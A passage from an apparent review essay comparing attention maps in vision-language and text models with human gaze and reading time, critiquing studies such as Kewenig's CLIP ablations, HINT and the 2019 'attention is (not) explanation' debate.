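Gemma's 0.63 mostly reflects object recognition. When a stop sign is in the scene, people look at it, and the words "stop sign" direct the model's attention to it. When the object was absent, Gemma's correlation fell to 0.15, and Qwen's fell from 0.53 to 0.21. Most of the decline probably comes from the attention maps, because the correlation for a model that other researchers had trained on these gaze data fell only from 0.68 to 0.54. Part of it could come from the people, whose search is less predictable when there is nothing to find.

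When the object was absent, Qwen's free-viewing map matched human search gaze better (0.29) than its search map did (0.21). That means attention from "remember" predicted where people would look for a missing bottle better than attention from "bottle" did. Perhaps both tasks draw people to the same conspicuous places, or to the middle of the picture.

Centre bias may contribute to the free-viewing results in another way. People looked closer to the middle when memorising a scene than when searching it, so a map that favours the middle would fit free viewing better even if it didn't reflect the goal. Zhang found that the places the models named in their written answers leaned towards the middle in free viewing but not in search. Zhang didn't run this analysis on the attention maps or include a centre-only map.

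The choice of layers also favours the crossed pattern. On 54 other photographs, Zhang looked for the layers whose attention best matched human gaze in each task. For search, these were layers 26 to 44 of 64 in Qwen and 4 to 12 of 30 in Gemma. For free viewing, no range of layers worked, so Zhang used a single layer, 24 in Qwen and 29 in Gemma. Choosing on separate photographs prevents chance from inflating the correlations. But the two maps come from different layers as well as different words, and Zhang chose the layers for their match to gaze in each task. A layer that highlights conspicuous objects under any instruction could have been chosen for free viewing. Comparing the two prompts at the same layers would show how much of the pattern comes from the goal itself. Gemma's 0.13 is low even though it comes from the layer chosen for free viewing.

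### Places a model names in its answer

The main correlations in Zhang's study are higher, but they come from the models' written answers rather than their attention weights. Zhang asked each model for the coordinates of the places it would examine, collected 20 answers per photograph, took up to five points from each answer and blurred the points into a map.

| Search, same goal for model and people | Named places | Attention weights |
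|---|---|---|
| Qwen, object present | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, object present | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Qwen, object absent | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, object absent | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The places Qwen named are part of its output, unlike its attention weights. In many scenes without the object, its written reasoning first stated that the object was absent and then listed where one might expect it. For a missing bottle at a buffet, it listed the area behind the stacked plates. A model can use such common knowledge about bottles in an answer even if its attention weights never resemble a search.

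When the object was absent, the places the model named matched people's gaze more than twice as well as its attention weights did. As with LLaVA's choice between the tie and the dress, the answers reflected information that barely showed in the measured weights. Zhang measured the weights from only one word of the prompt, so the information may have entered elsewhere in the processing.

The word "attention" in a paper's title doesn't always mean attention weights. For *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) recorded ten people looking at 33 scenes and asked GPT-4o for 20 to 25 points that viewers would look at. The map made from these points correlated with the average gaze heatmap at 0.515. But the prompt told GPT-4o to act as an expert on visual saliency, include a mild centre bias, and cover things such as hazards,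 faces, vehicles and text. The result shows that GPT-4o can describe typical human gaze when given these hints, but it isn't evidence about the model's attention weights. *Do MLLMs Exhibit Human-like Perceptual Behaviors?* (2024), a benchmark, also tests models by their answers, using multiple-choice questions such as which of four points a viewer looked at longest.

A model can also learn to point to places where people look. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, collected 7,109 gaze recordings from people reading charts, counting objects and searching pictures, and used them to train Qwen3-VL-8B to give image coordinates with each step of its written reasoning. Their score measures how much better the model's points predict human fixations than an even spread over the image would. It rose from 0.46 bits per fixation before training to 1.15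 after gaze-guided training and a further stage that rewarded correct answers. Fixations from half of the human participants predicted those of the other half at 1.97 bits.

An even spread is a weak baseline, because predicting that people look at the middle would beat it on most photographs. Centre bias seems to have mattered little here, though. As a control, Sarch and colleagues trained a model on fixations from the wrong images. It could still have learned a general preference for the middle, but it scored only 0.01 bits. Charts and counting tasks probably make people look all over the image.

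### Five places in 120 orders

A heatmap doesn't record the sequence of fixations, called a scanpath, so two viewers with identical heatmaps may have looked at things in different orders. For example, someone who looks at five places once each, for equally long, can do so in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), all of which produce the same heatmap.

The order of looks is essential for identifying anticipation. Suppose one listener looks at the cake after "eat" and at the train after "cake", while another looks at them in the opposite order. Only the first listener looked at the cake before hearing "cake", but a heatmap for the whole sentence would be identical for both.

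Zhang tested the order on scenes where the object was absent, since people needed only two or three fixations to find an object that was present. The test compared the sequence of places each model output with the first five human fixations, then repeated the comparison with the same places in random order. The models' order was hardly better than a random one during search and did somewhat better in free viewing.

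This may be partly because the prompt called for a ranking of places from most to least likely. People start from wherever they are already looking, so they may glance at a nearby shelf before a more promising table across the room. Zhang adds that the models have no eyes and don't produce their answers through a series of fixations.

An attention map from a single pass through the network has no order. A model that writes a caption produces a sequence of maps, one per word, but Christian and colleagues averaged them, so their scores can't show whether attention moved from a man to his truck in the same order as people's eyes did. Sarch and colleagues point out that their score also ignores order, as well as how long each look lasted and the model's internal attention.

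They cite *Matched outcomes, divergent gaze* (Kerkouri and colleagues, 2026), which compares visual search in people and multimodal models, as evidence that similar performance can result from different strategies. The models in that paper are foveated: like the human eye, they receive sharp detail from only part of the image at a time. Even models that have to look around an image may therefore find the same object as a person but search for it differently.

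A model trained on human scanpaths can partly predict them. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026) describes a vision-language model that learned to predict fixations one after another, including during search for a named object. It outperformed HAT, the strongest earlier model for this task, which scored 3.03 bits per fixation when the object was present and 1.68 when it was absent. This result does not show whether attention weights match human gaze in a model without such training.

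### Reading without pictures

Research on reading has run into similar problems. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compares attention in three transformer language models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5, with the time twelve people spent on each word as they read. The participants read film reviews to judge their sentiment and Wikipedia sentences to find relations between the people and things mentioned. For BERT, average attention in the last layer had little or no correlation with reading time. Correlations were much higher with attention flow, which treats the attention weights between layers as the capacities of connected pipes and calculates how much can flow from each word to the top layer. For sentences of most lengths, they were about 0.6 for the reviews and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Wikipedia, similar to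 those for E-Z Reader, a rule-based model of eye movements from cognitive psychology. Training BERT further on the two tasks did not bring its attention closer to human gaze.

People spend longer on rare words, so word frequency predicts much of their reading time without any analysis of the sentence, much as the centre of a photograph predicts where viewers look. For the film reviews, word frequency and the E-Z Reader both predicted reading time better than attention flow did, but for Wikipedia, BERT's attention flow did best. Much of the match between attention flow and reading time also seems to come from differences between types of words. Among nouns in the reviews, the correlation was only 0.16, and among proper nouns it was 0.12. The models apparently separated words like "of" from words like "director" but were poor at predicting which nouns readers would dwell on.

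Brandl and colleagues also tested which scores best identified the words BERT needed to answer correctly. They gave BERT the words one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly its confidence in the correct answer rose. The most effective scores came from two small networks trained only for these tasks, using an attribution method instead of raw attention weights. However, these scores correlated clearly less with human reading time than attention flow did.

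## Whether human-like attention produces human-like answers

The results for BERT show that an attention map can resemble human attention without marking what helps the model most. Yet the film-clip study's title claims that attention "drives" alignment between people and models. Alignment here means agreement between the probability a model gives a target word and people's ratings of how relevant the clip is to that word.

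Kewenig and colleagues support the claim by comparing CLIP models with different image encoders and by disabling attention in one of them. Both tests can show that a model depends on attention, but they don't vary how human-like that attention is. In visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture, researchers have varied this by training models on maps of where people looked.

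### Three ResNets and three transformers

The study compares three CLIP models that use a ResNet as their image encoder and three that use a vision transformer. The average correlation with people's ratings was 0.150 for the ResNets and 0.217 for the transformers. Kewenig and colleagues attribute the difference to attention and describe the ResNets as models without it.

However, CLIP's ResNets end in an attention layer, as Radford, Kim and colleagues explain in the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). An ordinary ResNet averages all positions in the image to get a single vector, whereas CLIP's version uses this average as the query for one step of attention. All the CLIP models in the study also use a transformer for the text. The study therefore compares image encoders that use attention in every layer with image encoders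 that use it only in the last step.

The comparison is close in some ways, because OpenAI trained all six models on the same images and captions for the same number of passes. But they also differ in other respects, even within the three pairs that Kewenig and colleagues matched by size.

| Pair (ResNet, transformer) | Image width in pixels | Width of the text encoder | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
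| Small: RN50x4, ViT-B/16 | 288, 224 | 640, 512 | 0.056 (p = .113) |
| Medium: RN50x16, ViT-B/32 | 384, 224 | 768, 512 | 0.174 (p = .003) |
| Large: RN50x64, ViT-L/14 | 448, 224 | 1024, 768 | 0.045 (p = .055) |

The ResNets had sharper images and wider text encoders, which would normally help them, so these differences are unlikely to explain why the transformers did better. However, the transformers had a clear overall advantage only in the medium pair. The size labels are also doubtful, since ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, and differ only in patch size.

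Three models of each kind are too few to establish much about architectures in general. There are only 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so a test that reassigned whole models could not produce a p-value below .05. The reported p-values, some below .001, presumably come from reshuffling ratings or clips, so they are evidence that these three transformers agreed with people better than these three ResNets did.

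Kewenig and colleagues report that the transformers' advantage is greatest when the target word is highly predictable, which they take as a sign that the picture is informative, but two of their analyses give conflicting results on this.

| Data included | Advantage in the permutation tests | Advantage implied by the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Most predictable 25% | 0.062 | 0.15 |
| Most predictable 50% | 0.089 | 0.09 |
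| Most predictable 75% | 0.042 | 0.03 |
| Most predictable 90% | 0.048 | −0.01 |

The last column is calculated from the published coefficients (0.216 − 0.0025 × the percentage). Its average is 0.066, the overall difference that Kewenig and colleagues report, so this is probably the right way to read the regression. It implies a large advantage in the most predictable quarter and none in the widest selection, while the permutation tests show a modest advantage throughout. The paper is also unclear about what "predictable" means. The text refers to human predictability, but a figure caption refers to the model's own probabilities. If the caption is right, each model was tested on a different selection of clips.

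The title's other claim, "not scale", also has weak support. Size made no significant difference among the three transformers, but with so few models only a very large effect could have been significant. In the regression covering all six CLIP models, size was among the main predictors of agreement. Outside CLIP, the much smaller FLAVA did slightly better than GPT-4 (0.42 compared with 0.40), while LLaMA with images reached only about 0.16. FLAVA, GPT-4 and LLaMA are all transformers, so attention alone doesn't ensure agreement with people.

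None of this involves gaze. Kewenig and colleagues could have tested whether the CLIP models with more gaze-like attention maps agreed better with the ratings, since the attention layer at the end of a ResNet also produces a map, but they report a gaze match for only one version of CLIP. The main text also omits the correlation with the ratings for BLIP, which matched gaze best, and the gaze match for FLAVA, which matched the ratings best.

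### Twelve layers at once

Kewenig and colleagues tested causation more directly by overwriting the attention weights in all 12 layers of CLIP ViT-B/32. The uniform version gave every patch the same weight. The shuffled version randomly reassigned the learned weights to patches without changing their sizes. The researchers ran the 100 clips through each version and used a regression to relate people's ratings to the model's probabilities.

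With learned attention, the slope was 0.063, so people tended to rate clips higher when the model gave the target word a higher probability. In both altered versions, the slope was 0.196 lower, at −0.133, so higher probabilities went with lower ratings. Kewenig and colleagues conclude that agreement with people depends on the specific content of the learned attention patterns.

This is right in a narrow sense, because the trained network evidently needs its learned weights. But most networks would fail if someone overwrote a central operation in every layer. Each layer of CLIP was trained on the normal output of the layers before it, and after the change it receives inputs unlike any in training. Kewenig and colleagues did not retrain the model, so the result doesn't show how well a network trained with uniform attention from the start could do. Their ResNets use attention only in the last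 step and still reached an average correlation of 0.150.

The identical coefficients are suspicious. Uniform weights remove every preference for one patch over another, while shuffled weights keep strong preferences but attach them to the wrong patches, so the two changes should damage the model somewhat differently. One possible explanation is that the damaged encoder produces almost the same vector for every frame, so the probability of "van" depends on the word and hardly at all on the film. Standardising the probabilities would then enlarge even tiny differences between words to the normal spread, and the regression would relate the ratings to a fixed list of word preferences. If both changes led to roughly the same vector, they would give the same slope, which could be negative by chance. A coding error that applied the same change twice would also produce identical results. Publishing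 the outputs of both versions for each clip would show whether either happened.

The p-values (all below .001) are also too low, because the regression allows for differences between participants but not between clips. With only 100 clips, a predictor unrelated to the ratings would typically have a correlation of about 0.10, positive or negative, with the clip averages. If clips account for about 34% of the variance in single ratings, as the study's ceiling implies, the slope of such a predictor would typically be 0.10 × √0.34, or about 0.06. The slope for learned attention, 0.063, is barely larger. This calculation assumes that the ratings were standardised, as Kewenig and colleagues seem to say. If the ratings stayed on a scale from 0 to 1, the same slope would mean 6.3 points out of 100, which would be harder to attribute to chance.

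Even with perfect statistics, the ablation could not show that the gaze-like part of attention matters, because it removed every part at once. Some of the model's 144 heads may give more weight to the places people look at, while others move information between parts of the image in ways that have no human counterpart. Removing either kind could have caused the loss of agreement. Kewenig and colleagues also left BLIP's cross-attention intact, although it matched gaze best.

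A separate analysis in the study correlates the gaze match with how human-like a model's internal representation of each segment was. For BLIP's cross-attention, the correlation was 0.164 while the gaze match was rising, which amounts to less than 3% of shared variance. For CLIP, it was close to zero while the match was rising and −0.101 while it was falling. The negative value means that segments with a better gaze match tended to have less human-like representations. Kewenig and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, as a sign that losing the match with gaze goes with poorer representations.

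### Removing only the gaze-like part

A more informative ablation would alter the gaze-like part of BLIP's cross-attention and the rest of it by equal amounts. Researchers would first record gaze from people who had not read the target word. They could then alter the attention map for each clip in four ways and compare the model's probabilities with ratings from other people.

| Change to the attention map | Agreement with ratings if gaze-like attention matters |
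|---|---|
| Move a tenth of the weight away from patches people looked at | Falls |
| Move a tenth of the weight away from patches people ignored | Changes little |
| Replace the map with gaze from the same clip | Rises or stays the same |
| Replace the map with gaze from another clip | Falls |

Small changes to one layer at a time would keep the later layers' inputs close to normal. Researchers could also retrain the model briefly after each change to see whether it can learn to do without the missing part.

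People tend to look at things that matter, so if moving attention away from the van reduces agreement, the reason may be that the van is relevant, whether or not anyone looked at it. Researchers would therefore have to compare patches that are equally relevant to the word but that people looked at for different lengths of time. A speaker's face, for example, attracts many looks even when it gives no clue to the next word.

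*Attention in Reasoning* (2022) reports a simpler replacement experiment with UpDown, a question-answering model that uses attention weights to combine the regions an object detector has found in a picture. Random attention lowered the model's accuracy by 7.39%, while ground-truth attention, which marks the regions needed for the answer, raised it by 8.00%. The gain is more informative than the loss because damage to the network can't explain an improvement. Better-placed attention can evidently improve answers. But marking the relevant regions gives the model part of the solution, and the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy would rise as much if the attention matched where people look.

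### Training a model to look where people looked

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected human attention maps by giving people a question and a blurred picture, and letting them sharpen parts of the picture to find the answer. The sharpened parts form a map of what people chose to see in detail, though not a recording of their gaze. The attention models of the time did not seem to attend to the same regions. Das and colleagues only compared the maps, but others soon used their data to train models.

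One reason to do so was that models often made little use of the picture when answering. For example, a model can answer "yellow" when asked the colour of bananas that are green in the photograph. The VQA-CP dataset penalises this by changing how common each answer is between training and testing. The most common answer to questions about sports, for instance, might be "tennis" in training but "volleyball" in the test.

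Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried two ways of making UpDown rely more on the picture. One was to train its attention weights to rank the regions of a picture as people did. The weights became more human-like, but the model depended on language habits as much as before. The researchers explain that the layers after the attention step can ignore the picture even when attention falls on the right region. This is direct evidence that human-like attention is not enough to produce better answers.

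Their second method, HINT, trains an attribution score instead of the attention weights:

1. For each region, calculate the average value of the human map inside it and outside it, and divide the inside value by the sum of the two. A region with 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside gets a human importance of 0.75.
2. Calculate how strongly the score of the correct answer responds to small changes in the region's features. This is the network's importance for the region.
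3. Find every pair of regions that people and the network rank in opposite order, and add the difference between the network's two scores to the training penalty.
4. Adjust the whole network to reduce this penalty together with its ordinary error in answering questions.

As a formula, the penalty is

L = Σ |α₁ − α₂| + λ L_task

where α₁ and α₂ are the network's scores for a wrongly ranked pair, L_task is the ordinary error and λ sets its weight. HINT reached 46.73% on VQA-CP, about 7 percentage points above the base model, although human maps were available for only about 6% of the data. People also judged models trained with HINT to be more reasonable and trustworthy. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that these models had learned to use similar evidence to people.

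A model can learn human-like attention without human attention data. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (2018) describes a model trained on maps that a program built from existing descriptions of objects and regions. Its attention matched human maps better than that of models trained on human attention, and its accuracy was competitive with the best at the time. But researchers can only tell whether the content of such maps improves the answers by also training the same model on maps with the wrong content.

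### Irrelevant maps helped just as much

Such a control is the main contribution of Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan's *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (2020). They trained UpDown with HINT on the human maps, on inverted maps that marked what people had ignored, and on random numbers. In one random version, they drew new numbers on every pass through the data so that the model could not learn to rely on the same wrong regions. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs, and the rank correlation between the model's attribution scores and the human maps.

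| Maps used for training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions | Correlation with human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 0.011 |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 0.102 |
| Inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | −0.005 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 0.051 |
| Random, redrawn each pass | 71.9% | 48.1% | 0.057 |

Training with human maps made the model rely on somewhat more human-like regions, but its accuracy rose by about 8 points whatever the maps contained. The differences between the four trained versions were not significant and were much smaller than this gain. The versions trained with human maps and with wrong maps were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions. A second method, which used regions taken from people's written explanations, had a similar result, with 49.1% accuracy for relevant regions and 49.2% for irrelevant ones.

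The drop in training accuracy suggests that HINT improved test accuracy mainly by weakening the model's tendency to answer "no". In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test, so anything that weakens this tendency improves the test score. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions about numbers, which require finding and counting objects, and from 47.2% to 47.5% on all other questions.

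Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model without any maps, using a penalty that pushed the scores of all possible answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying the penalty to 1% of the training data produced a test accuracy of 48.9%, slightly better than HINT with human maps. On VQAv2, where the answers are similarly distributed in training and testing, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. A model that had learned to use the picture better should have improved there too.

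This is strong evidence that the accuracy gain did not come from the human content of the maps, but weaker evidence that resemblance to human attention can't matter, because training produced so little resemblance. A correlation of 0.102 is still very low. Even with human maps, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions only about 30% of the time. UpDown is also much older and simpler than current vision-language models.

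*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) raises another objection, that these evaluations use poor data. The object detector often misses what the question is about, so training can't teach the model to rely on it. Some methods also mark too many objects as relevant. In the GQA dataset, marking every detected object that overlapped enough with the right location gave 5.4 relevant objects per question, but only 2.6 when the content had to match as well. If more than half of the "relevant" objects are irrelevant, a comparison with irrelevant maps will understate the value of good ones. That is a fair reason to repeat the control with better data, but HINT's original result still isn't evidence for human-like attention, since random maps produced the same gain.

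### Gaze guidance in current models

Later work has used real gaze, though not always for training. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) had 30 licensed drivers watch two-second clips from 100 traffic videos and predict whether an accident was about to happen. They gave five vision-language models the same task and, in one condition, enhanced the parts of each frame where people had looked. They call this a training method, but they didn't change the models' weights.

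The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed accidents and false alarms. People scored 0.46 on the earliest clips and 0.88 on the last ones before the event. The best unguided models reached 0.62 on those last clips. Gaze guidance improved the three open models by about 4% and the two closed ones by less than 1%. A plain instruction such as "Pay special attention to the vehicle" helped more (7% and 6.5%) and required no gaze data.

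The guidance did not make the models' priorities more human-like either. For InternVL-3, the best open model, Ryu and Wallraven used an attribution method to rank seven kinds of things in the scene, such as vehicles, people and sky, and compared the ranking with people's gaze. With or without guidance, agreement between the model and people was lower than agreement among people. Agreement was higher on videos the models judged more accurately in only one of six conditions, ordinary driving with the written instruction (p < .01). Six tests would produce at least one such result about 6% of the time even if no relationship existed.

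The main experiments don't include a control that uses gaze recorded from a different video. Without one, the small improvement could come from enhancing any part of the road, or from making moving vehicles more conspicuous. Enhancing the middle of every frame would be another useful comparison, since drivers mostly look ahead.

Sarch and colleagues used a wrong-image control when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on human gaze, but their score measures how well a model predicts where people look. To find out whether human gaze improves the answers, researchers need to compare the accuracy of models trained on the right gaze and the wrong gaze, as Shrestha and colleagues did with maps for UpDown.

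## When attention weights count as an explanation

Even if human-like attention doesn't make a model more accurate, an attention map could still explain why the model gave a particular answer. The argument that leads from gaze to such an explanation has three steps:

1. People look at the cake when they hear "the boy will eat".
2. The model's attention map highlights the cake after the same words.
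3. Therefore, the cake in the picture determined the model's output.

The third step does not follow. A model may complete the sentence with "cake" because words for eating and cake often occur together in text, in which case it would give the same answer for a picture of an empty room. Better gaze data can't show whether the model used the picture, because they measure people. The argument needs evidence that the attention weight on a part of the picture tracks how much that part contributed to the output.

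### Why people can't judge faithfulness

A faithful explanation has to reflect what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people can't judge this by looking at the explanation. Anyone who understood the model would not need an explanation, and others can only say whether it seems sensible. Knowing the right answer doesn't help either, since a faithful attention map of a mistake may look wrong. If a model completes "the boy will eat the" with "train", an attention map centred on the cake would match human gaze but not explain the mistake.

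An explanation also has to do more than help its users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) doesn't settle whether attention weights count as an explanation, despite its title. Akula and Zhu divided 180 people into nine groups, eight of which saw some kind of explanation for an image classifier's predictions. Heatmaps did not help people predict when the classifier would be right. But the experiment didn't test attention weights, because the classifier was a convolutional network and the heatmaps came from attribution methods. It also didn't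 test faithfulness, because it measured how well people predicted the classifier's performance, not whether the heatmaps reflected how the classifier reached its outputs.

People can judge whether an explanation is faithful if they know what the model relies on, for example because they planted the decisive clue in its training data. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, warns that a method that works on data with known explanations may not work on real data.

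Researchers have instead tested faithfulness by changing models or their inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests back to three assumptions.

| Assumption | What would count against an attention map |
|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | Another model makes the same predictions with a different map |
| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if it reasons similarly | The map changes although the input and the decision hardly do |
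| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Removing the highlighted parts leaves the decision unchanged |

All three are doubtful as general rules. A person can work out 6 × 4 by multiplying or by adding four sixes, and the answer doesn't show which. Independence fails whenever parts of the input work together, as "man" and "ride" did for the people who looked at the motorbike in York.

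Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. They propose asking instead for which models, tasks and inputs an attention map is faithful enough to be useful. This standard is sensible, but they leave open how to measure it.

### "Waste" and "was"

Much of the evidence on attention comes from three papers published in 2019. Most experiments in the first, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text one word at a time in both directions, carrying information from each word to the next. A single attention layer then averages the resulting word vectors, and the model calculates its answer from that average.

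Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. For comparison, they tested a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

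They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of words two measures rank in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.37 means that about 69% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The ranges in the table cover the two possible answers in each task.

| Task | BiLSTM: weights and gradients | BiLSTM: weights and leave-one-out | Simple model: weights and gradients |
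|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| News: business or world | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Online posts: hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes: diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes: acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

Long texts contain many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that, despite the same noise, agreement was much better in the simple model and between gradients and leave-one-out scores. A later objection is harder to answer. Chaszczewicz cites work from 2021 that found little agreement among a range of attribution methods, so disagreement with one of them is weak evidence against attention unless there is reason to think the other method is right.

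In the second experiment, which doesn't depend on any other measure of importance, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured the word "waste", but alternative weights that favoured "was" produced the same probability that the review was negative. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. Results were similar for many other texts, though not for the notes of patients with diabetes, which probably contain a few decisive words.

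This is good evidence that the model did not need its original attention weights to reach these answers, but it doesn't show that the word "waste" was unimportant. In a BiLSTM, the vector at "was" can contain information about "waste", so moving weight from "waste" to "was" may leave the model with much the same information.

### Removing the items with the highest weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) applied an easier test to attention. The weights only had to show which of the vectors entering the attention layer mattered, not which words did. Serrano and Smith set one vector's weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating.

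The results for single items partly supported treating attention weights as an explanation. Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often redundant, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

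They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention weights ranked importance well, removing the items with the highest weights first should change the decision after few removals. Removing items in order of their gradients usually took fewer removals. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient ranking changed the decision first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without this mixing, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

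Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Their study supports this more firmly than Jain and Wallace's correlations do, because if removing items in the order of one ranking changes the decision after fewer removals, the decision evidently depends on a smaller set of items at the top of that ranking.

### Does another explanation make the first one wrong?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlations but object to their alternative weights. A trained model calculates its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one.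 If a review contains two damning phrases, an attention map that highlights one isn't wrong just because another map could highlight the other.

The second point is right about redundant evidence, but it doesn't make every attention map an explanation. For the review above, the shuffling suggests that the prediction hardly depended on the weight given to "waste".

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models with uniform attention weights. On both news tasks and the short film-review sentences, these models did almost as well as models with learned attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news tasks and trained whole models to test whether alternative weights were possible under their stricter condition. On the remaining four tasks, they found models with clearly different weights and nearly the same predictions, so the stricter condition does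 not remove the problem. Training can therefore produce attention maps that are misleading as explanations.

They then tested whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals by training a small network that processes each word separately and giving it fixed attention weights from another model. The table shows F1 scores.

| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Small network, uniform weights | Small network, LSTM's learned weights | Small network, alternative weights |
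|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The learned weights helped the small network on every task. On the film reviews, the alternative weights made it much worse than uniform weights did. On the anaemia task, the alternative weights worked as well as the learned weights, but were also more similar to them.

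Learned attention therefore favours words that are useful for the task rather than arbitrary ones. But a map of the words that human readers consider important would probably pass this test of usefulness too, so passing it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution about treating attention as the one faithful account of a model's decision.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

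None of the three papers tested a transformer. Jain and Wallace tried the scaled dot-product formula that transformers use and got comparable results, but only with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. Serrano and Smith caution that multi-head attention and self-attention may behave differently. Chaszczewicz also cites a paper arguing that the three studies covered too narrow a range of tasks and that attention is more informative on others.

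The problem most likely to carry over to transformers is that information from different parts of the input gets mixed before the attention layer being examined. Attention weights were a better guide to a model's output when the model kept words separate until that layer. In ViT-B/16, each patch can take in information from every other patch in each of 12 layers. BLIP's cross-attention uses patch vectors that have already passed through such an encoder, much as the attention layers in 2019 used word vectors that had already passed through a BiLSTM.

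The small effect of shuffling attention weights in text classifiers is less likely to carry over to transformers. Changing the last step of a text classifier is a milder intervention than changing every layer of a transformer. When Kewenig and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in all 12 layers of CLIP, the relation between the model's probabilities and people's ratings changed considerably.

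### How 0.2 can outweigh 0.8

The arithmetic of attention gives reasons to doubt that the weights explain the output of any model. One is that a patch with a small weight can contribute more than a patch with a large weight if its value is large enough, as the balloon did in the three-patch example. Suppose the cake patch has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and the train patch has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. The cake contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the train contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.40, which is five times as much with a quarter of the weight.

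If both values are 2, the weights make no difference. The output is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2, and with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 it is also 2. A recurrent network can come close to this by spreading the same information over many word vectors, which may be one reason shuffling had so little effect.

A residual connection adds the attention step's output to the vector already at that position. If that vector is 10 and the step above adds 0.48, less than 5% of the result comes from attention. The attention map shows how the 0.48 was divided, but not how small it was relative to the result.

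Averaging over heads can also hide which weights affected the answer. One head may give the cake a weight of 0.9 and the train 0.1, while another gives the cake 0.3 and the train 0.7. The average is 0.6 for the cake and 0.4 for the train. But if later layers use only the second head's output, the train had the higher weight in the head that affected the answer.

Mixing across layers causes a different error. Suppose that after the first layer, the vector at the cake's position is 30% cake and 70% train, and the vector at the train's position is 20% cake and 80% train. In the second layer, 90% of a word's attention goes to the cake's position and 10% to the train's. The second layer's map is almost entirely on the cake, but the share of information that originally came from the cake is only 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.29, or 29%, and the other 71% came from the train.

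### Value norms, attention rollout and gradients

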